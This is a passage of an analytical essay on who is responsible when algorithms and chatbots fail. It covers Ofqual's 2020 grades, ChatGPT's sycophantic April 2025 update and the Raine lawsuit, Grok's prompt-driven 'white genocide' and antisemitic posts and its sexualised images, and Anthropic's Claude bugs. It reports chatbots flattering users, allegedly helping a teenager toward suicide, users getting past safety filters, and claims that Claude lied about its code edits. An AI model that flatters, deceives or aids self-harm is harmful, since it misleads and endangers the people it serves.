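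Ofqual had also tested 11 or 12 models on 2019 data. It picked the one it found most accurate overall and checked that it did not favour particular social or ethnic groups. Excluding schools with fewer than ten entries, the model came within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of pupils in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. Ofqual found the accuracy comparable to that of ordinary exam marking, where a second senior examiner would often give a different grade.

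These tests are a weaker defence than they sound. They assumed that teachers would rank their pupils correctly, which nobody could check. "Within one grade" is also a loose standard when a single grade can decide whether someone gets a university place. Duong estimated in *How bad were Ofqual's grades* that even an error rate of one in four would mean 180,000 wrong A-level grades. A similar error rate might be tolerable in an exam, where a pupil's grade at least depends on their own answers. Ofqual had consulted on its principles in the spring, but it did not publish the technical details until results day, too late for outside statisticians to change anything.

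Ofqual had less excuse for misgrading pupils like Maya. It estimated that the problem of strong pupils at weak schools affected about 0.2% of grades. On 31 July the exam board Cambridge Assessment told the education department that it had identified between 400 and 4,000 such pupils, depending on the model. Ofqual had looked for ways to correct these grades in advance, but its legal advice was that any extra rule would involve arbitrary judgments, so it left them to appeals. Taylor later admitted that Ofqual had let some grades through "knowing that they would need to be changed on appeal", Tes reported in *‘Obviously wrong’ A level grades ‘allowed’ by Ofqual* (2021).

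### The "mutant algorithm" and other explanations

On 26 August, Johnson told pupils at a Leicestershire school that their grades "were almost derailed by a mutant algorithm", as quoted in PublicTechnology's *Johnson blames ‘mutant algorithm’ for exams debacle* (2020). The word "mutant" implies that the formula had changed from its original form, which it hadn't. It held grades close to those of earlier years, as Williamson had directed, and it lowered Maya's kind of grade for reasons Ofqual had identified beforehand. The answers to the three questions set out at the start are that the formula followed its specification, people chose its settings over alternatives, and they foresaw much of the harm.

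Johnson may well have had a better explanation available. Two days earlier, a senior official, MacNamara (2020), had written *Exam results 2020*, a memo on what went wrong that the UK's public inquiry into the pandemic later published. It was addressed to someone who had chaired the emergency meeting that closed the schools, probably Johnson. MacNamara began with the education department's decision to prioritise resisting grade inflation. She noted that nobody had tested this aim early on, although the government was being far more generous elsewhere, for instance in paying furloughed workers' wages. She also criticised the treatment of outliers and the department's failure to examine the technical side of a model it may not have understood.

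Taylor's written statement said that the approach had failed to win public confidence even while "operating exactly as we had intended". He told MPs that the "fundamental mistake" was to think the public would ever accept it. The following year he said that "the mistakes were made by humans, not machines", according to the Centre for Progressive Policy's *The Guardian covers paper written by former Ofqual chair Roger Taylor* (2021). This account suits a former chair of Ofqual, since it moves attention from the regulator's design to the minister's policy. But Taylor also said that Ofqual could have refused the instruction and was entirely responsible for the design.

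Statisticians outside government focused on how Ofqual and its counterparts had built their models. The day after the results, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) asked the statistics regulator to review the models and the process behind them. The Society's vice-president, Sharon Witherspoon, blamed a "lack of transparency" for distress to thousands of students (Research Live, *Statistics regulator to review exam results models*). The Society had earlier offered to help Ofqual but, according to Robert Halfon, chair of the Education Committee, felt that Ofqual's conditions made this impossible.

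The Office for Statistics Regulation agreed to a review but said it would not judge individual results or the best way to award grades without exams. *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* instead looked for lessons about public trust across all four UK countries, which had used broadly similar methods. Whittaker reported in *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash* that the review found the grading system had failed to win that trust.

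Parliament's Education Committee had warned in July that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged pupils, according to Jotup's *Ofqual questioned on summer exam results* (2020), a repost of the committee's notice. When its members questioned Ofqual in September, they raised different possible causes. Halfon asked why Ofqual hadn't done a trial run on the 2020 grades in June or July, when it could have found the anomalies. Ian Mearns doubted the aim of preventing grade inflation. Caroline Johnson suggested that the mistake was cancelling the exams, and Taylor told her that this was "exactly right".

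None of these explanations depends on a coding error, but they differ on whether a better design would have helped. Taylor thought not, pointing out that similar models had also failed in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. MacNamara thought officials could have corrected many of the problems before results day. Based on the numbers, each appears to have been right about a different group of pupils. Correcting the outliers would have spared at most a few thousand pupils some of the most indefensible results. It would have changed few of the roughly 281,000 lowered grades, because most of those followed from the decision to keep results near the level of earlier years.

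## ChatGPT's flattering update of 2025 and the lawsuits over its design

Ofqual could calculate beforehand which grades its formula would lower, but OpenAI has no such formula for its chatbot ChatGPT, which runs on a language model that learned how to answer from examples and feedback. In April 2025 the company updated this model, GPT-4o, and ChatGPT began to flatter its users. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two post-mortems, in the second of which it called the launch a wrong decision. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, blaming the design of the same model.

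*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, says the flattery had "laughable and sometimes worrisome results". Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* says the updated model endorsed harmful statements, and calls this behaviour sycophancy, the researchers' term for a model pursuing people's approval at the expense of a good answer. OpenAI itself listed fuelling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions among the effects.

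OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### How users' ratings became part of the training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer post-mortem, explains how the company trains its models. OpenAI takes a model that has already learned from a large body of text and trains it further on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, software scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores come from several "reward signals". One might measure whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, and another whether users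 like it. OpenAI chooses the signals and how much each one counts.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside ChatGPT's answers. This was sensible, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed the update's changes had together weakened its "primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check".

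In an invented example, someone asks a model about putting their savings into a weak business idea, and the model writes one frank answer and one flattering answer. Two signals each score both answers from 0 to 1.

| | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Users' ratings | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Total if ratings count for 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| Total if ratings count for 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

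Training favours the frank answer when the ratings count for less than 37.5% of the total, and the flattering answer when they count for more. Giving the ratings too much weight is therefore enough to produce flattery, even if nobody wants it and the code has no bugs.

In the real case, OpenAI used more than two signals and did not publish their weights. It had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the problem together, so the ratings were probably only part of the cause.

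### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before the launch, OpenAI ran the new model through standard sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests focused on people trying to misuse the model, but also covered high-stakes subjects such as suicide. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with reactions to the old one. The users seemed to like the new model.

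The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences between answers, and how they used ChatGPT. OpenAI had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would likely do well. The company acknowledged that the tests "didn't have the right signals" to detect the problem.

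Some of OpenAI's expert testers, staff who talk to each new model to judge whether its behaviour feels right, reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about changes in its tone and style, and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but had no test for it in its launch process.

The company therefore had to weigh good test results against its testers' vague worry. It launched the update because users in the trial had responded well, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call". The decision was easier to defend beforehand than it is now, since a company that stopped a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little. But the testers were the only part of the process that had picked up the problem.

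### What OpenAI "missed" and what it decided

The first post-mortem, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was much vaguer about the company's decisions. It said OpenAI had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and that desirable qualities such as supportiveness could have "unintended side effects", but it did not mention the testers' doubts or the choice to launch despite them.

In its second post, OpenAI acknowledges that choice directly ("we decided to launch"), but it also describes an oversight, referring in the title to what it "missed" and later to a "blind spot" in its tests. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the company failed to recognise the flattery and also decided not to act on the warning it had. "Blind spot" is less convincing for the missing test, since OpenAI knew about the risk and its Model Spec, the published rulebook for how its models should behave, already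 discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI had either given other tests priority or not made this one a condition of launching.

By the definitions at the start, the flattery was closer to a bug than anything in Ofqual's formula, because the model didn't follow its published rules. But it resulted largely from decisions about rewards, tests and the launch. Willison (2025), a software developer, called the incident "an AI personality bug", which fits the model's behaviour but doesn't cover the decision to launch it. OpenAI didn't say in either of its posts who made that decision, or whether the company hoped a more likeable chatbot would be used more.

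OpenAI promised changes to address the causes it had identified. It said it would test for sycophancy before launches and let problems with a model's personality or honesty block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to announce even subtle changes.

### The Raine family's case

Adam Raine, a high school student in California, died on 11 April 2025, two weeks before the flattering update. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 26 August (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, 2025). The family alleges that Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it, and that it gave him encouragement and practical help with suicide when he needed someone to intervene.

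Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers filed that autumn, calls Adam's death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices. GPT-4o remembered personal details by default, wrote as if it had feelings, and affirmed what users told it. The lawyers believe OpenAI built these features to keep people talking, and argue that they made Adam depend on the chatbot and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to about a week so that it could launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event.

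Their other main argument concerns the rules for conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse content promoting, encouraging or depicting self-harm. In the first Model Spec, in May 2024, OpenAI told the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, and not to "change or quit the conversation". A February 2025 revision moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section on risky situations that called for extra care, but still prohibited encouraging or enabling it.

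The lawyers describe the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording they quote is narrower. They attribute the later changes to a desire for more engagement. OpenAI may also have had a better reason, because a flat refusal gives a distressed person neither a listener nor a crisis line number. But if a chatbot built to be agreeable continues the conversation, it may reinforce the person's despair. This was a trade-off, and the February rulebook mentioned a "direct conflict between empowering the user and preventing harm".

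The family has a stronger argument that OpenAI had options between making ChatGPT refuse to talk and having it never end a conversation. ChatGPT could have directed Adam to human help and then ended the conversation. OpenAI already made it refuse requests for copyrighted text. According to the complaint, the company's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but no safeguard ever ended a conversation. If that is right, OpenAI's situation was like Uber's in Tempe, because its software had detected the danger but nobody had set it to respond forcefully enough.

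The effect of the rule changes on Adam is harder to show. His lawyers point out that his use grew from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, after the February revision. But someone whose condition is getting worse may turn to a chatbot more often, so the timing alone can't show whether the heavier use or the decline came first.

On the day the family sued, OpenAI offered a different explanation in a blog post that the complaint quotes. It wrote that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training "may degrade" in long ones. The lawyers call this a distraction from the relaxed rules, but they also use it as evidence of a defect. They cite later OpenAI tests in which GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100% of the time with single prompts but only 73.5% in longer conversations.

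The two explanations differ over whether the model broke OpenAI's rules because its safeguards wore down or followed rules that were too lax. The exchanges that the family describes seem to contain both failures, because ChatGPT was following its rules when it kept talking and breaking them when it gave help. The rule-breaking may also stem from a design choice, since the company chose how to test the model, and a test made up of single prompts couldn't reveal what happened after hundreds of messages.

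### OpenAI's answer: misuse and other causes

OpenAI responded in court in November 2025, calling the death a tragedy but saying it was "not caused by ChatGPT" (Claims Journal, 2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts that began years before he first used it.

The filing also listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. OpenAI argued that Adam had broken its terms, which forbid asking ChatGPT for advice about self-harm. TechSpot reported that the company also cited a clause telling users not to rely on the chatbot's output as their only source of facts. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reported that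 the company also claimed he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get around its safety filters.

Adam's use does seem to have been misuse in the sense of use that the maker had ruled out. That does little to explain the chatbot's responses. OpenAI had written detailed instructions for conversations with suicidal users, so it clearly expected to have some, whatever its terms allowed. It is hard to accept that a use was unforeseeable when the rulebook provided for it. A clause in the terms also offers little protection to a teenager in crisis, who is among the people least likely to be guided by it. (The string of alternatives joined by "and/or" looks like a lawyer's way of keeping every defence open, so it may not reflect what OpenAI thinks happened.)

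The claim that Adam disguised his intentions deserves more weight, because a model would have had more trouble recognising the danger if he presented his questions as something other than a plan to harm himself. However, the family's account includes messages in which he was explicit. The 100 referrals to help don't settle the matter either, because ChatGPT could have given both the referrals and the harmful answers.

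OpenAI's point about Adam's history concerns whether the product caused his death, which is a separate question from whether it was badly designed. Even a badly designed chatbot might not have changed the outcome for a particular person. But a history of suicidal thoughts doesn't show that the design was harmless, since the safeguards exist to protect people with such a history.

In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the family had quoted selectively from Adam's chats. It said it had given the court the transcripts under seal to limit how much sensitive material became public. The family then chose to keep only part of them sealed. The full conversations should make it easier to judge how often the chatbot redirected him and how open he was about his intentions.

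### Garcia v. Character Technologies and the cases in late 2026

Megan Garcia had already made a similar argument in court. She sued Character Technologies, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. In January 2025 the company asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the case. Its first argument was that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, rules out liability for allegedly harmful speech (George Mason University slides, 2026).

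In May 2025 the judge let most of the claims proceed, saying she was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She allowed product liability claims about defects in the app, but not about the ideas its characters expressed. This helps explain why later plaintiffs stress memory settings, refusal rules and missing safeguards more than the wording of any one answer. The decision did not bind California's courts, and it only let Garcia try to prove that the design was defective.

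Lawsuits against OpenAI multiplied, and in February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 of them, including the Raines' case, under one judge. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions as well as suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI said it expected more cases and asked the public to reserve judgment because initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances.

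A related federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He found that it did not overlap enough with the state cases to justify waiting for them, a finding that has no bearing on whether the design was defective.

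In a single week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five groups of private plaintiffs sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, but also present sycophancy as evidence that it manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence. The April 2025 post-mortems suggest a less deliberate process, in which the company rewarded the model for winning users' approval without realising how much flattery would result. That lack of intent wouldn't excuse a company that kept the design after learning of its effects.

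By 1 December the coordinated group had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (late 2026) described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

### Did candour help outsiders, and did it cost OpenAI?

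Outsiders could learn more from OpenAI's second post-mortem than from its first. Willison had criticised the first as "relatively thin", but he likened the second to a good post-mortem of a computer outage and valued its description of how OpenAI builds and tests updates. Other developers could learn that they should not test a model with the same kind of feedback they trained it on, and that they should take experts' doubts seriously even when the metrics look good. However, they could not check OpenAI's diagnosis, because the company published neither the weights of the signals nor the test results.

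The Raines' lawyers, Edelson PC, quote the first post-mortem as an admission that GPT-4o's answers were "overly supportive but disingenuous". They leave out the sentence's opening words, which limit it to "this update", a version that OpenAI released after Adam's death. The second post-mortem could help either side, because it shows that OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but believed its main reward signal had kept the problem under control until April.

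This quotation comes from the vaguer post, so being vague did not protect OpenAI. The family's case also depends much more on Adam's conversations and the successive rulebooks than on the quotation. Publishing those rulebooks made it easy for outsiders to see what OpenAI had changed and when, though the family's lawyers could probably have demanded them in court even if OpenAI hadn't published them. Admissions can become evidence, and Bernard and Hendrix note that the attorneys general cite OpenAI's own statements about a 2026 incident involving its AI agents. But OpenAI already faced at least a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT when it made those statements, so the risk of being quoted in court had not stopped it from disclosing failures.

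## How xAI explained Grok's offensive posts and images

When Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, caused two scandals in 2025, xAI blamed the system prompt, the written instructions that a developer gives a model before every conversation. OpenAI traced ChatGPT's flattery mainly to how it had trained the model. A system prompt is much easier to change, because editing it requires no retraining and takes effect at once.

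xAI also owns the social network X, where anyone can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply, so other users soon notice the effects of a bad instruction. A third scandal, over sexualised images, came in early 2026. The explanation that newspapers reported then may not have come from xAI at all.

### "White genocide" and the unauthorised change

On 14 May 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about "white genocide", the unfounded claim that white farmers in South Africa face organised killing. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes a user who asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was accurate and got a reply about farm attacks that never mentioned baseball. The remarks stopped within hours.

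The next day, xAI announced that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. The change directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the company's review process. VentureBeat, which printed the full statement, pointed out that xAI did not say who had made the change, exactly what they had changed or how they had avoided the review.

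If this account is right, the model followed its instructions, and the fault was in how xAI controlled those instructions. Many people suspected Musk, partly because of the hour of the edit. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that he often made similar claims about South Africa and repeated them after the incident. That gives him a possible motive, but it isn't evidence that he edited the prompt.

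Something similar had happened in February, when users found that someone had told Grok to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". By his account, xAI knew three months before the May incident that one person could rewrite Grok's instructions. The company may not have known about the May edit, but it could have foreseen one like it.

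### The July posts and the "upstream code path"

In June 2025 Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised to overhaul the chatbot. He asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. Some replies were false, such as a claim that exposure to second-hand smoke isn't real. Over the weekend of 4 July, xAI added lines to Grok's published prompt telling it to assume that the media was biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated.

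On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate" and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI paused Grok's replies that evening.

The company's explanation came late that Friday, and Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes it. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to an "upstream code path", meaning code that prepares the chatbot's input, had added "deprecated" instructions that were no longer supposed to be in use. They stayed active for 16 hours. Engineers looked for the harmful lines using ablations, tests that remove parts of a system to see what changes. One line described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others instructed it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging".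 According to xAI, these lines made Grok continue whatever hateful talk it found in a thread.

The timing partly supports this account. The published line about political incorrectness was already there by 7 July, when The Verge reported it, but the Hitler posts came only after the code update. The 16 hours ended at about 6 p.m. Eastern time on 8 July, roughly when Grok's replies started to disown the earlier ones. The published line may still have made the posts worse.

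A bug explains only part of the episode, however. The old instructions may have come back by accident, but someone had written them, and they closely resembled what Musk was publicly asking for that summer. After the posts, xAI removed the permission to be politically incorrect from the prompt of Grok 3, the model then in use, but a similar line appeared in the prompt of its successor, Grok 4, as The Decoder reported. The new version kept the instruction's aim but added a condition, asking for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims".

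xAI also stressed that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", in the wording that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) reproduces. This is probably true in the sense that the company had not retrained Grok that week. It doesn't follow that the training was sound. None of the lines that xAI quoted mentions Jews or Hitler, so what they brought out had to come from the model or from the posts it was reading. xAI could have tested how much the model contributed by giving the same lines to other companies' models, but it described experiments only on the instructions.

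Two days earlier, Musk had given a simpler explanation, saying that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts" and too easily manipulated. This fits xAI's finding that Grok was copying its users' tone. But Grok made some of the Nazi references without any prompting, and being too compliant is itself a property of the system.

### An apology that a user ordered

In late December 2025, X users discovered that they could tag Grok under someone's photo and have it edit the picture. Many asked it to put women in bikinis or underwear, and Grok posted the results publicly, often under the woman's own post. Musk reposted pictures of himself and Bill Gates in bikinis, according to a CNN report that KEYT carried. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million Grok images on X in the nine days from 31 December, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before Musk's posts. That count includes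 harmless pictures as well as some that sexualised children.

On 2 January 2026 Reuters quoted a reply to a user in which Grok blamed "lapses in safeguards" and said that it was "urgently fixing them". xAI's only answer to Reuters was "Legacy Media Lies", according to *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (Mishra and Sriram, 2026). The Canadian broadcaster CTV asked xAI whether a spokesperson or the AI had written the reply and received the same three words.

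Several outlets nevertheless treated the reply as a confession. CBS News called it an "admission", and The Daily Beast ran the headline *Elon Musk’s X Admits Grok AI Created Twisted Child Images*. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) showed that Grok wrote the apology in response to a user's request for a "heartfelt apology note". When another user asked for "a defiant non-apology", Grok wrote that the images were "just pixels" and that anyone who couldn't handle innovation should log off, so neither reply shows what xAI thought.

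xAI had helped to create the confusion. It had published its July apology on Grok's own account, and a TechCrunch journalist, Ha (2025), in *xAI apologizes for Grok’s extremist & antisemitic posts*, could say only that the posts "appear to be" an official statement. Journalists even disagreed about a shorter notice from 8 July, on removing "inappropriate posts". Czopek attributed it to Grok, while Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* attributed it to the company. The chatbot is a poor witness to its own failures in any case. On 8 July it had put its Hitler posts down to "an earlier model iteration", and three days later xAI ruled the model out as the cause.

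The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* argues that such headlines let xAI's executives avoid responsibility by presenting the chatbot as the one taking it. Psychologists have tested whether people do shift blame onto a humanlike AI. These headlines also did more direct harm by giving readers the impression that a repair was under way. On 6 January, Wired's reporters still counted at least 90 images of women in swimwear or various states of undress in under five minutes. Reuters later changed its headline. A more accurate one would have led with xAI's refusal to answer.

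### What the company did say about the images

In an official statement, X's safety team put the responsibility on users, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it (Salvaggio, 2026). Musk wrote that he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He acknowledged that "adversarial hacking" of Grok's prompts might sometimes do something unexpected, in which case "we fix the bug immediately" (quoted in TechRadar).

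The people who asked for these pictures certainly share the blame, but most of them didn't need to hack anything, because a plain request in a public reply was enough. Musk's explanation better fits the users who took up his challenge to break Grok's image moderation, which several quickly did, according to NPR's Huo. It may also fit some of the images of children, since they broke X's stated policy of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. Putting an adult stranger in a bikini doesn't seem to have broken any rule xAI had given Grok.

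X's first response is also hard to reconcile with the idea that the edits were a bug. On 8 January it limited Grok's image tool on X to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images, but subscribers could still request them. About a week later, X barred all users from asking Grok's account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing, and The New York Times found that Grok then largely ignored such requests. X could presumably have imposed that limit before launching the feature.

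The company also seems to have been warned. The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reported that X's safety staff had repeatedly told managers that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. It also reported that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals. Both claims rest on unnamed sources. But xAI had already made permissiveness a selling point by launching a "Spicy" mode for sexually suggestive videos in 2025. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* reported that a share-sale filing by SpaceX, the Musk company that now owns xAI, lists the mode among those "designed to generate more candid, direct, or less reserved" outputs.

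### The regulators' questions

Regulators asked about decisions X had made before the images appeared. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacted the company on 5 January and opened an investigation a week later. Among other things, it asked whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service, according to SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026). The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission asks whether X sent it a risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them.

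A company can fail these tests without any fault in its software. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse images as a "low risk item". Vergnolle concludes that Grok's guardrails were "not missing by accident" and that the company had removed them or never built them. The evidence of warnings and a tiny safety team makes this plausible, but removing safeguards and never building them are different decisions, and only xAI's internal documents could establish which one the company made.

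Neither investigation has produced a finding on the images. In October 2026, Ofcom narrowed its case to X's duties on illegal content, after X had fixed a separate flaw that let unverified accounts see some age-restricted pornography (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). X answered Ofcom's first questions in January, but Ofcom has declined to publish the reply, so X may have given the regulator a fuller explanation than it gave the public.

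In February, OECD's *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026) recorded that Reuters could still get such images from Grok after the January restrictions. This doesn't necessarily contradict The New York Times, which was describing requests to Grok's public account, because people can also use the chatbot in other ways. *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July the Labour MP Jess Asato asked the High Court in London to make xAI build permanent safeguards into Grok. She was in effect asking for a change to Grok's design rather than another patch.

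### How good is xAI's defence?

xAI has a much better defence for the two episodes in 2025 than for the images. An employee who evades a review does cause a real process fault, and the company may be sincere in saying that the result violated its values. It responded to the May incident by publishing Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, promising stricter checks on changes and setting up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers.

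Publishing the prompts let outsiders check some of xAI's decisions. The Verge used them to report the "politically incorrect" line a day before the Hitler posts. In its July post-mortem, xAI also quoted the instructions it blamed, whereas OpenAI never revealed how much weight it had given to users' ratings. A few days later, xAI admitted that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's opinions when asked for its own. Willison (2025) could link to the line xAI added to stop this, which told Grok to rely on "independent analysis" and not on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI.

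But a published prompt shows only part of what controls a chatbot. If separate code added the old instructions in July, as xAI says, people reading the main prompt might not have seen them. Grok 4's prompt also contained no instruction to consult Musk's views. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes tests from that April in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as leading sources of misinformation, although xAI said the prompt hadn't changed. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for openness about the company's other methods of control.

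### Why a single line could do so much

A language model bases its reply on all the text it receives, including the system prompt and the user's question. Developers train models to give the system prompt's instructions priority. A line about South Africa was therefore present when someone asked about baseball, and in every other conversation Grok had on X that morning. Two computer scientists told 404 Media that someone who wanted to change a chatbot very quickly, without regard for side effects, would edit the system prompt. More careful methods exist. Platformer contrasts the May edit with an experiment in which Anthropic made its model Claude keep bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge by locating the parts of the network that represented the bridge and amplifying them.

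One line in a prompt could change a chatbot's subject or tone, but experts disagreed about whether it could make a chatbot praise Hitler. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school that owns PolitiFact, told Czopek that "a single sentence can fundamentally change" how these systems respond. Solomon Messing, a researcher at New York University, told Engadget that a change in training was a likelier cause. He said that relying on one prompt to keep Grok from Nazi rhetoric would be "like attaching the wings to a plane with duct tape", and that he would have prevented racist answers through training, or at least run a hate-speech detector on the output.

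Messing spoke before xAI identified the old instructions, which make a change in training seem less likely. His point about the missing protection still holds, and it reconciles the two experts' views, because a sentence in the instructions can greatly change a model's behavior if there are no other safeguards. The developer decides how strong those safeguards are.

xAI had chosen to set Grok's political tone through a few lines of text and to let the chatbot post in public without an effective check on what it wrote. Musk wanted it to be less deferential to the media and said so repeatedly. The arrangement had a real advantage, because the company could correct Grok's behaviour within hours, but it let a mistake spread just as fast. A check on outgoing posts would have reduced that risk without making the prompt any harder to edit. On the evening of 8 July, after the Hitler posts, the notice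 on Grok's account announced that xAI had taken action "to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X".

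## Claude's degraded answers in 2025: a case of real bugs

In the cases so far, critics often found a decision behind what a company or an official had called a fault or bad luck. Users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, also suspected a decision, but the company documented faults. In August and September 2025, many users complained that Claude had become worse at programming. One Reddit user called it "significantly dumber", and others accused it of lying about the changes it had made to their code, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms technical bugs after weeks of complaints* (2025).

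Some users thought Anthropic was deliberately throttling Claude, and others suspected it of using a "quantized" version, which stores the model's numbers less precisely and is cheaper to run. Anthropic had a possible motive, since running a large model takes a lot of expensive computing power. The timing also made these suspicions more plausible. On 28 August Anthropic tightened the usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, and the next day it announced that Opus 4.1 had been giving worse answers. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) reproduces the notice, in which the company blamed an update to its "inference stack", the software that runs the model, and mentioned that it often changed this software to make it more efficient. In I Like Kill Nerds' *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025), a paying customer wondered whether Anthropic had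 "intentionally degraded quality to manage load, then lied about it".

Willison (2025) noted that complaints about a model getting worse often prove unfounded. Users said this of OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023, and many observers attributed their complaints to the novelty wearing off.

In a status page notice on 9 September, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic confirmed two bugs and denied ever lowering quality on purpose because of demand. Eight days later it published a full post-mortem, *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), which describes three faults.

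### The three faults

The first fault sent requests to the wrong servers. Anthropic was preparing some servers for a version of its Sonnet 4 model that could read about a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. From 5 August, its software sent some shorter requests to those servers, and the answers were worse. This affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

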